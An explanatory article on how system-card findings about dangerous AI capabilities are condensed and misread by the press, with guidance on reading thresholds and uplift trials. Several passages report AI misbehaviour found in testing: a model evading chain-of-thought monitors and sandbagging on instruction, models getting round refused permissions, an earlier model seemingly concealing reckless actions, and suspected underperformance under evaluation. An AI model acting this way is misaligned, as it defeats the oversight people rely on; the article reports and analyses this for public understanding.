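# How the Public and Press Read Dangerous Capability Findings in AI System Cards

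## What system cards are and how their findings reach the public

A system card is a document, usually published on the day an AI model is released, in which the developer reports how it tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards it put in place. Outsiders get most of what they know about whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon from these documents. Few people read them in full. A finding normally reaches the public as a sentence in a news story, after several people have shortened it, often removing details needed to interpret it.

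### From the model card to the system card

System cards descend from the model card, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed for a conference held in January 2019. Most of the paper's nine authors worked at Google, and they had fairly narrow software in mind. Researchers had shown that commercial face recognition systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and buyers had no document that would have warned them. Mitchell and colleagues proposed a one- to two-page record for every released model, with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They wrote two samples, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that detects toxic comments. Above all, they wanted developers to break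 results down by group (age, sex, skin type and their combinations), because a good average can hide poor results for some groups.

Model cards spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,000 of them and lists lessons on Code.org and Kaggle that taught people to write them. But the cards did not become uniform. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared 100 cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, with the documentation of five leading commercial models. It found 947 different section names, and information about usage alone appeared under 97 of them. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

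General-purpose models strained the format further. Two pages can list the ways a smile detector fails, but nobody can write such a list for a system that writes code, answers medical questions and operates a computer. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025), which reviewed 68 papers on how developers report evaluations, points out that the 2019 template has no dedicated place for safety tests and risk assessments. System cards give those tests most of their space. They also cover the whole product, which includes the model and the filters, monitoring and access rules around it.

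They are also much longer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026). An anonymous wiki page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives "245+" pages for the edition that Anthropic had corrected twice within a week. The joint card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long in the archive copy that Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card* describes, about 160 times the upper limit that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind.

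### What a current card contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page without page numbers, but it has more than 75 numbered figures. Its main headings give a fair idea of how much it covers.

| Section | What it holds |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety Overview | A seven-point summary |
| 2. Model Data and Training | A short account of how OpenAI trained the model |
| 3. Internal Deployment | Controls on the model's use inside OpenAI |
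| 4–7. Model Safety, Robustness, Health, Hallucinations | Responses to harmful requests, resistance to manipulation, medical answers, factual errors |
| 8. Alignment | Tests of whether the model respects restrictions and deals honestly with users |
| 9. Monitorability | Tests of whether a monitoring system can catch the model misbehaving |
| 10. Preparedness | Dangerous capability tests in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, followed by the safeguards |
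| 11. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Results for two cheaper models, added on 22 September |

The findings most likely to make news, on weapons and hacking, are in section 10, after teenage safety, health scores and hallucinations. Training data, which had its own section in the 2019 template, gets one sentence. No main section covers performance by demographic group.

A reader needs five words to follow the rest, and the Astra card supplies an example of each.

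*Capability* is what a model can do. For example, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of 22 pieces of software and asked it to break into them. Astra succeeded on 10, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on one.

*Propensity* is what a model tends to do in a given situation. OpenAI set both models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby, outside the assignment, so that attacking it amounted to cheating. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time. Astra never did. Astra is therefore the stronger hacker and, in this test, the less inclined to hack what it should leave alone, which means that "more dangerous" and "safer" can both cite a true number from the same card. (OpenAI adds that a zero here is limited evidence about other tasks.)

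*Safeguards* are measures that limit misuse, such as trained refusals, classifiers that block requests, and restricted access. When asked to write a working demonstration of an attack, Astra completes 2.4% of test tasks under the standard arrangement and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access tier for approved defenders. The gap reflects what OpenAI permits each group of users to do. Someone who quotes only the 2.4% is describing the safeguards and tells the reader very little about Astra's underlying capability.

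A *threshold* is a capability level at which a developer has promised in advance to strengthen safeguards or take other action. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and building working attacks on them without human help. Using both benchmarks and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that Astra had done so.

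*Elicitation* is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. In one trial, OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 subordinate agents against a widely used web browser. The first successful attack took 29 hours, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. OpenAI therefore describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Who writes a card, and when

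The developer writes the card about its own product, with contributions from outside testers. The Astra card includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the security firm Irregular, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. OpenAI edits the document in which these results appear, and the testers' access varies. Apollo, which had three days of access, found low rates of misbehaviour. However, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the effort setting, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

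OpenAI promised in its pre-release post, *Path to Astra*, that details of its testing would come in the system card "at launch". The card appeared on the day of the release, 3 September 2026, so reporters had to absorb it while also covering a new product. Anthropic, however, published the Mythos Preview card for a model that it released only to selected companies, and some models come out before their card or without one.

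A card can also change after the first stories have run. OpenAI revised Astra's on 9, 22 and 29 September. On 9 September it expanded its warning that a test without failures does not establish that a model is reliable, the caveat reporters most needed on launch day. On 22 September it corrected Astra's health scores after finding an error in the test set-up, and added results from updated versions of several alignment tests. One of these tests measures how often a model tries to get round a refused request for permission. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 5% in the body of the card and 7.3% in the appendix. Each figure is correct for the version of the test that produced it, so readers can't check a quoted figure unless the writer also gives its date.

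### From card to headline

Astra's monitorability shows how a finding shrinks on the way out. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, in what developers call a chain of thought, and a second model can read it to look for signs of misbehaviour. In section 9 OpenAI reports how well Astra could escape such a monitor, and the answer depends heavily on what the testers told Astra and what the monitor could see:

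- OpenAI told Astra to fail a set of questions on dangerous knowledge deliberately and to evade detection. A monitor reading only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, against nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a reconstruction of the company's own systems in secret. A sensitive monitor that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning missed almost nothing.
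- OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, without asking it to hide anything. Astra wrote less, and the monitor's detection rate fell substantially.

The top of the card condenses these findings into a short passage with no figures. OpenAI keeps the main condition, that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It omits the last result on the list, in which nobody asked Astra to hide. So the findings first lose detail within the card itself, and in this case the omission makes OpenAI look better.

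The summary also omits how often the models were flagged for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that overstep what the user wanted. OpenAI writes there that Astra received "roughly half as many" higher-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Section 8 gives the counts as 34 flags against 73 in 54,218 tasks, a fall from about one task in 740 to one in 1,600. "Half as many" would also describe a much more worrying result, such as a fall from one task in two to one in four.

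OpenAI published the same summary separately on launch day as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and a reader in a hurry could reasonably stop there. It also published a launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which presents the model as a product. The post reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* opens with a line from a press call in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" (artificial general intelligence). The line under the headline summarizes all of section 9 as "harder-to-monitor reasoning" and doesn't mention the instructions to evade.

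Even a short article can explain how a finding was produced. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* covered the same finding for a general audience and noted in one sentence that much of the evidence came from tests in which researchers deliberately pushed Astra to evade monitoring.

Rewrites and summaries add a further round of selection. Ars Technica put 20 hours of psychiatry in its headline on the Mythos Preview card. The card does cover those sessions, and the story also mentions that Anthropic was holding the model back because of its skill at finding security flaws, but a person who saw only the headline would not have guessed that. The opening summary of *Overview*, a wiki devoted to the same card, gives the rate of destructive actions as 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier, but leaves out the kind of task and the number of attempts. Readers can't tell from this whether the 0.8% refers to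 ordinary requests or to tests built to provoke the behaviour. The difference matters a great deal, and developers know it. OpenAI repeats through the Astra card that many of its error rates come from deliberately difficult cases and do not represent normal use.

Social posts about system cards mostly share excerpts. The forum post *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* warns that its list over-represents "concerning" items, but people who share the items rarely repeat such a warning. One item is a staff survey in which 1 of 18 respondents thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Quoted without the 18, the result reads as a claim that Anthropic's staff think so. Another forum post, *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, describes the card as too long to present and quotes one notable passage, where Anthropic describes rare cases of the model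 taking reckless measures and seemingly concealing them. Anthropic attributes the apparent concealment to "earlier versions of the model". Without those words, the passage reads as a charge against the model Anthropic released, though the behaviour came from a version that nobody outside the company was offered.

As a finding is retold, writers probably drop test conditions, model versions and denominators first, because these details look like technicalities and take up space. Each writer can also assume that interested readers will check the original.

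### One document, many readers

Reading the original card is harder than it was in 2019. Mitchell and colleagues listed seven kinds of reader for a model card, including machine learning practitioners, policymakers and people affected by a model, who might use the card to seek a remedy. A two-page card for a smile detector could plausibly serve all of them. In the Astra card, a corporate security team can learn how to receive alerts about the model's behaviour, and a safety researcher can study the design of dozens of tests. But a voter who wants to know whether the model makes a biological attack more likely has to read through protein-binding predictions and refusal-adjusted scores.

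Dhar and colleagues found a recurring complaint in the research they reviewed that too many technical terms shut non-experts out. More disclosure will not necessarily help. Mamirov and colleagues used three language models to score how completely developers document their models, and the leading companies reached about 80%. The scale gives credit for including specific information, so a company can raise its score by adding pages that make the card harder for a newcomer to use. In *Critique of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the online critic taejavu counted only 7 of the 244 pages explaining why the model was too dangerous to release. The count comes from one hostile reader, but a member of the public would probably also start by asking why the model was too dangerous to release.

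Developers also have to consider that attackers may read system cards. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into because attackers could use them before the makers fix the flaws. For the same reason, the safeguards section is, according to OpenAI, a public summary of a longer internal report, which its safety advisers and leadership relied on when they judged the safeguards sufficient for Astra's launch.

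## How to find what a card claims about a dangerous capability

A developer's main claim about a dangerous capability usually fits in one sentence: the model has reached a threshold, or it hasn't. The evidence may be a hundred pages further on, mixed in with results that played no part in the decision. Seven questions help a reader find the claim and see what it rests on:

1. Which threshold is at issue?
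2. Which tests bear on it?
3. Which version of the model did the testers use, and were its safeguards on or off?
4. How hard did the testers try?
5. What result would have crossed the line?
6. Who made the judgment?
7. What did the company do as a result?

Developers rarely answer all seven questions in one place, and sometimes they skip one. If an answer is missing, the claim may still be true, but the reader has to take part of it on trust.

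### The questions applied to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models. In its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI recommends Astra for the hardest projects and the cheaper Sol for everyday work. It judged each model separately in three categories of danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length in his newsletter, thezvi, quotes the verdicts:

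| Category | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Meets Critical | Meets Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | Meets High | Meets High |
| AI self-improvement | Meets High | Does not reach High |

That makes six verdicts, and "GPT-6.2 is High in self-improvement" is true of only one of the two models. The levels also mean different things in different categories. High in biology, as OpenAI explained it in 2025, means that a model could meaningfully help novices create *known* biological threats, which is far less than inventing new ones. OpenAI applies Critical in cybersecurity to a model that can either discover and exploit unknown flaws unaided or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. A reader who sees only the word "Critical" can't tell which of these OpenAI means.

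The danger of self-improvement is less obvious. OpenAI worries partly that a model doing research inside the company could corrupt that research, for example by altering test results or misleading researchers about experiments. The damage might look like ordinary work and carry over into later models. OpenAI also considers the risk that a research agent might obtain credentials or model weights, the files that make up a trained model.

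The contents list is the quickest guide to which tests count. For biology, OpenAI uses separate headings for the evaluations it used to assess High, those it used to assess Critical, and "additional informational assessments". It also separates the informational tests in the other two categories. A reporter would be wrong to present an alarming score from an informational assessment as the reason for the verdict, even if the score is quoted accurately. The cybersecurity heading is looser, since its tests only "inform the assessment" of Critical. Experts probably judge what those tests don't settle, as they did for GPT-6 Astra in September.

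Mowshowitz lists the card's five tests for self-improvement. In the two at what OpenAI calls the Initial Stage, the model has to find out why past OpenAI experiments failed and write small programs that speed up a calculation on an OpenAI chip. The three at the Secondary Stage are closer to research. The model tries to cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an already trained model on a fixed budget, and use competition data to build prediction software that can rival reference solutions. Mowshowitz thinks these bounded tasks are good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company, but too few to give a full picture alone.

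Some coverage misjudged the effect of safeguards. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* warned banks that OpenAI had put models on "open sale" with capabilities comparable to those it had reserved for vetted security teams two weeks earlier. The underlying capabilities may well be comparable, but most customers get a version that refuses the riskiest requests. At launch, OpenAI planned to reduce cybersecurity refusals only for a small group approved under a separate tier, Daybreak Red. The warning still has some basis, because OpenAI also found that the new models resisted jailbreaks (tricks for getting past refusals) less well than earlier ones, and it adjusted what they refuse as a result.

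The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* handled the same problem well in September. It reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. It also reported that the model was tested without production safeguards and that the public version would refuse such requests.

OpenAI explained in its August updates to GPT-5.6 that it measures capabilities at a model's maximum reasoning effort. It runs safety tests, such as those on disallowed content, at the lowest setting, which accounts for most use. Anyone who compares a hacking score with a refusal score may therefore be comparing results from different effort settings. OpenAI calls the maximum setting "an upper bound of capabilities", but other prompts or tools might draw out more, so it is safer to treat the results as a "lower bound", the phrase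 OpenAI uses for GPT-6 Astra's results.

Even thorough testing can produce a low score if the model holds back. OpenAI saw more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and the biology results are oddly inconsistent. Mowshowitz reports that scores fell slightly on OpenAI's tests for High capability and rose slightly on those for Critical. Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. Mowshowitz's best explanation is that Astra sensed it was being tested and underperformed, deliberately or not. This is a guess, and tests of different skills could easily produce results this mixed. Until someone settles the question, a low biology score from this model is rather weak evidence that it lacks the skill.

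Comparing the two models can help show what would have crossed the line in self-improvement, because OpenAI put them on opposite sides of it. According to OpenAI's launch post, Sol comes within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, and Mowshowitz found that the gap on OpenAI's general capability index was also very small. General ability is therefore unlikely to explain the different verdicts. The explanation is more likely to be in whichever of the five tests gave different results for Astra and Sol.

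OpenAI itself makes the determination about a dangerous capability. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the card, says that its internal Safety Advisory Group may review such determinations and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Outside testers supply evidence, and they don't always agree. The UK AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier in cybersecurity, while Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. An accurate account would attribute the verdict to OpenAI and report the institute's result separately.

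OpenAI then released both models. It narrowed access to the more permissive versions, expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment for internal training. The "Critical" level doesn't by itself rule out a launch, though readers may take it to mean "too dangerous to release". OpenAI did hold back an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

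### Reached, treated as reached, cannot rule out

OpenAI "determined" that the GPT-6.2 models *meet* their thresholds, which means the company looked at the evidence and concluded that the models have the capability. This is the strongest of three verdicts that readers tend to treat as the same.

With GPT-5.6, the previous generation, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" three models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. In June 2026, Anthropic used the same verb in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, where it said it would "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities, Anthropic's level for help with known chemical and biological weapons. A developer that treats a threshold as reached applies the safeguards without claiming to have demonstrated the capability. It may be unsure whether the model has the capability, or it may find the safeguards easier than a study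 that would settle the question. Readers therefore can't tell from the wording whether the model is just short of the threshold or well past it.

*Cannot rule out* is a weaker claim still. In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. By 1 September, OpenAI had learned enough from further testing to decide that Astra did meet the threshold. The headline "Astra reaches critical cyber level" would have been false in August but true in September.

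A tentative verdict can still have large consequences. OpenAI's verdict of "cannot rule out" led it to pause work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the model's weights. A writer who dismisses the phrase as corporate hedging would miss this, though reporting it as a finding would still misstate the evidence.

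Companies also blur the categories. In its August announcement about Astra, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as a model it had "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold", whereas the card had used the word "treating". Few people would notice the difference, and it usually does little harm, but anyone tracing how capabilities have grown would record a demonstrated level when the card had described only a precaution.

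Negative verdicts also vary in how clear they are and how much risk remains. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, its threshold for help with *novel* chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models and said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It was therefore accurate to report that the model was below the threshold, but it would have been badly wrong to report that Anthropic found no serious risk.

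### Whether the results support the verdict

A reader can work through all seven questions and still not see how the scores lead to the verdict. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that this was normal. He said OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were publishing strong results and concluding that their models were not too dangerous, mostly without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

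His examples are specific. OpenAI reported four biology tests for its model o3. It said that o3 was close to the maximum on one of them, and on the other three the model matched or beat human experts. OpenAI placed its models "on the cusp" of the High threshold but didn't say why these scores fell short of it, or what scores wouldn't have. DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human comparison. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its line for biological weapons and repeatedly observed that it was weaker than Claude Opus 4, which is no reason to think it safe. (A less able chemist than the best one in the building may still be able to make a poison.)

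Stein-Perlman also thought the scores themselves were too low because testers had not tried hard enough. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from an older Claude model, while METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the two figures were not directly comparable. DeepMind's score on another test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when DeepMind allowed the model several attempts, as a real user could.

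Companies can reasonably argue that a high score is weak evidence that a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. The tests of the time were short and self-contained, and a model can answer expert questions about viruses without being able to guide someone through months of laboratory work. But this defence helps only a company that states it and says which harder test it would accept as proof. Stein-Perlman was asking for roughly this kind of account, in which each company explains how it interprets its results and what would change its mind.

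The record since then is mixed, but OpenAI has improved in at least one respect. It said GPT-5.6 was below Critical in cybersecurity because the models could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in testing. That failure closely matches the threshold's definition, so a reader can see what success would have meant. The headings in the GPT-6.2 card address another of Stein-Perlman's complaints by separating the tests behind a verdict from those that are merely informational. He also doubted that test results changed companies' decisions much, but the August pause on Astra work is evidence against that.

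### Claude Mythos 5.2 and an unstated line

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) explains that the two are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes the same arrangement for the previous pair. Capability findings about Mythos 5.2 therefore also describe the model underneath Fable 5.2, but a Fable user can't use all of its capabilities. When Fable blocks a risky request, an older model answers instead: Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

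Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2. Mowshowitz quotes the card's account of an exercise behind the decision, in which participants worked with the model on one of two scenarios, concerning bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. Graders then scored the reports:

- No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4.
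- In the bacteriophage scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the rare-earth scenario 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 is highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but a poor judge of what is new and which technical details matter. This is a fuller argument than Stein-Perlman found in 2025. The low feasibility scores support the conclusion that the model did not cross the threshold, but the time saved grew by nearly 80% from one model to the other. Anthropic does not say what result would have crossed it, such as a 5 for feasibility or 30 working days saved. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but also thinks Anthropic should say what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold. Otherwise, each new model can be a modest improvement on the last, and nobody outside the company can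 tell how close the models are to the threshold.

He asks the same question about cybersecurity. Anthropic says the model can't run cyber operations "completely and autonomously", and so hasn't reached the company's second tier. The model scored near the maximum on one test of writing attacks and solved 341 of 869 tasks on another, ExploitGym, where some tasks have no solution. Readers can't tell whether these results fall above or below the threshold, because they can't see where it is.

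### The dispute over AI research

A model can cross Anthropic's threshold for AI research by fully automating AI research at the company or by doubling the pace of the company's overall progress. In the card, Anthropic said it believes that using Mythos 5.2 internally does not double that pace, and it listed limitations of the model as support. METR, which tested an early version, was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate the research.

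A few days before the release, METR had published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz gives the central figure as 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 refits of the statistical model, the result was 2 or more. METR also acknowledged that the true figure might be as high as 3. *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report from Denar.mk, rounded the estimate to "approximately double" and noted that much remained uncertain.

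Mowshowitz objects that nobody could confidently conclude from such an estimate that the factor is below 2. He thinks the limitations Anthropic listed would be fairly easy to overcome, and concludes that the company should have treated the threshold as reached.

However, the two sides are talking about different models. METR's estimate is for an unreleased internal Anthropic model that METR calls Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. For the card, METR tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Mowshowitz acknowledges all this but replies that Models 3 and 4 are reasonably close in ability. If Model 4 is stronger, the best guess for Mythos 5.2 would be somewhat below 1.88, which would make Anthropic's "no" more likely right than wrong. But the margin is thin, and "cannot rule out" would have matched the evidence better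 than a flat "no".

One of Anthropic's earlier reasons has also weakened. In June, Anthropic pointed out that Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers and that its capabilities were on the expected trendline. In the Mythos 5.2 card, the company accepts that the trend has steepened, because a change of slope now fits its capability index better than the one-time jump it had reported before. METR relayed Anthropic's report that the model solves a clear majority of a set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work.

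The day after the release, Anthropic said that it *had* met the threshold. The statement came in an update to its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's policy applies when the company either observes *or expects* the specified acceleration. Anthropic said it based this determination on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The card's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 therefore still stands, because it covers only that model, but the company as a whole has met the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks current models have met it too. He also finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to stay under 2, though his only evidence is that the early version was better at research.

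A reporter relying only on the card on 9 November would have correctly written that Anthropic considered its AI research threshold unmet. By the following evening, that sentence needed a correction because of information in a filing for investors.

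## How to read "no meaningful uplift"

Claims about biological danger often rest on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. The graders who thought Claude Mythos 5.2 had saved its users 15 working days were making a rough estimate of uplift. A trial gives a firmer estimate by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. If researchers then report "no meaningful uplift", they may mean that they couldn't detect a difference, that they found one too small to worry them, or that they ruled out any difference large enough to matter. Readers tend to take all such reports in the third sense, but few trials are big enough to support it.

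### Differences and ratios

Let p0 be the share of people who succeed without the model and p1 the share who succeed with it. Uplift is either the difference p1 − p0, in percentage points, or the ratio p1/p0.

The difference between two success rates and their ratio can leave opposite impressions of the same result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises success from 1% to 3%. The difference of 2 points sounds negligible, but the ratio of 3 sounds alarming. If a second model raises success on an easier task from 50% to 60%, the difference is 10 points but the ratio is only 1.2. The ratio measures how much the model changes one person's chances, while the difference measures how many more people succeed, which is 20 in every thousand who try with the first model and 100 with the second. A writer who gives both success rates lets readers work out either figure.

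### A trial with 153 novices

Uplift trials are rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers in July 2025 and listed a trial only for Anthropic. The largest public trial in a real laboratory came from outside the companies. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that brings together the major AI developers, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

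For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

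The researchers had announced in advance that their main result would be how many people finished all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift is therefore −1.4 percentage points as a difference, or 0.79 as a ratio. This gap is too small to show that AI made the novices worse, since one more finisher in the AI group would have made it five in each group.

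A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The textbook version takes three steps:

1. Find the standard error, which measures how far chance alone tends to move the result: √(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points.
2. Multiply it by 1.96, which gives about 7.5 points.
3. Add this to the observed difference and subtract it, which gives a range from roughly −9 to +6 points.

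This formula is a little unreliable with so few successes. Hong and colleagues used one better suited to rare outcomes and got a range of −9.9 to +6.9 points.

If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, a gain of 6.9 points would raise it to 13.5%. The trial is therefore compatible with AI doubling a novice's chances, but also with AI making success much rarer. The interval for the ratio is also wide, from 0.24 to 2.62.

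The trial provided so little evidence on its main question because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Even if AI had tripled the odds, that chance would have been below 75%.

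The separate tasks tell a reader somewhat more, and on them the choice between difference and ratio changes the ranking.

| Task | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
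| Producing a harmless virus | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The AI group's success rate exceeded the internet group's by the most percentage points in growing cells. The ratio between the two rates was largest for measuring RNA, where few people in either group succeeded. Every interval in the table includes the possibility that AI had no effect, though the one for growing cells only just does. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference.

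Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a "typical" task of this sort by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%, or roughly six to one. This analysis was post hoc, meaning that they had not planned it before the trial, and such analyses deserve some suspicion because researchers can choose the one that gives an interesting answer. But here it makes sense to pool the tasks, since each alone had too few successes to show much. (The upper limit of 2.62 matches the one for the main result by coincidence. It comes from a different calculation about a different quantity.)

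A headline writer could accurately quote either the abstract's "no significant difference" or the 1.4-fold increase. The abstract's conclusion that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures is slightly stronger than the main result supports, because the trial could not rule out a doubling, which would surely be substantial. A fair one-sentence summary might be: "In a trial of 153 novices, about 5% of those with mid-2025 AI models and 7% of those without finished a set of laboratory tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling."

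### "At most a mild uplift"

Press coverage of an earlier study shows how such a result can change by the time it reaches readers. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. On a 10-point accuracy scale, participants with GPT-4 scored higher on average than those without it, by 0.88 points among biologists and 0.25 among students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was not large enough to be conclusive.

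Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* stayed fairly close to that, although the study's participants only wrote answers and did not try to create a weapon. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* went further and described the added risk as negligible. So did the title of a forum post, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, though its author noted in the text that the study was too small to detect small effects.

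Some headlines turned the result into a probability. The headline of The Independent's *ChatGPT creator building ‘early warning system’ for AI biological weapon* added that OpenAI "says it probably won't happen". *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* made the same mistake. OpenAI had measured how much people's written answers improved. It had not estimated the probability that someone builds a weapon, and nobody can derive that from 0.88 points on a grading scale.

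DailyAI reported the same data under nearly the opposite headline, *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024). Gizmodo sarcastically told readers that they were "fine… probably!"

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, thought the study should leave people more worried than comforted. His main objection concerned statistical significance. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Someone who makes many comparisons will get a few such results by luck, so statisticians sometimes apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two groups of people. If each combination counts as a comparison, there are 50, so the threshold drops to 0.1%, and none of the results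 met it.

Marcus replied that the study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and that a single question needs no correction. He has the better argument on this point. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

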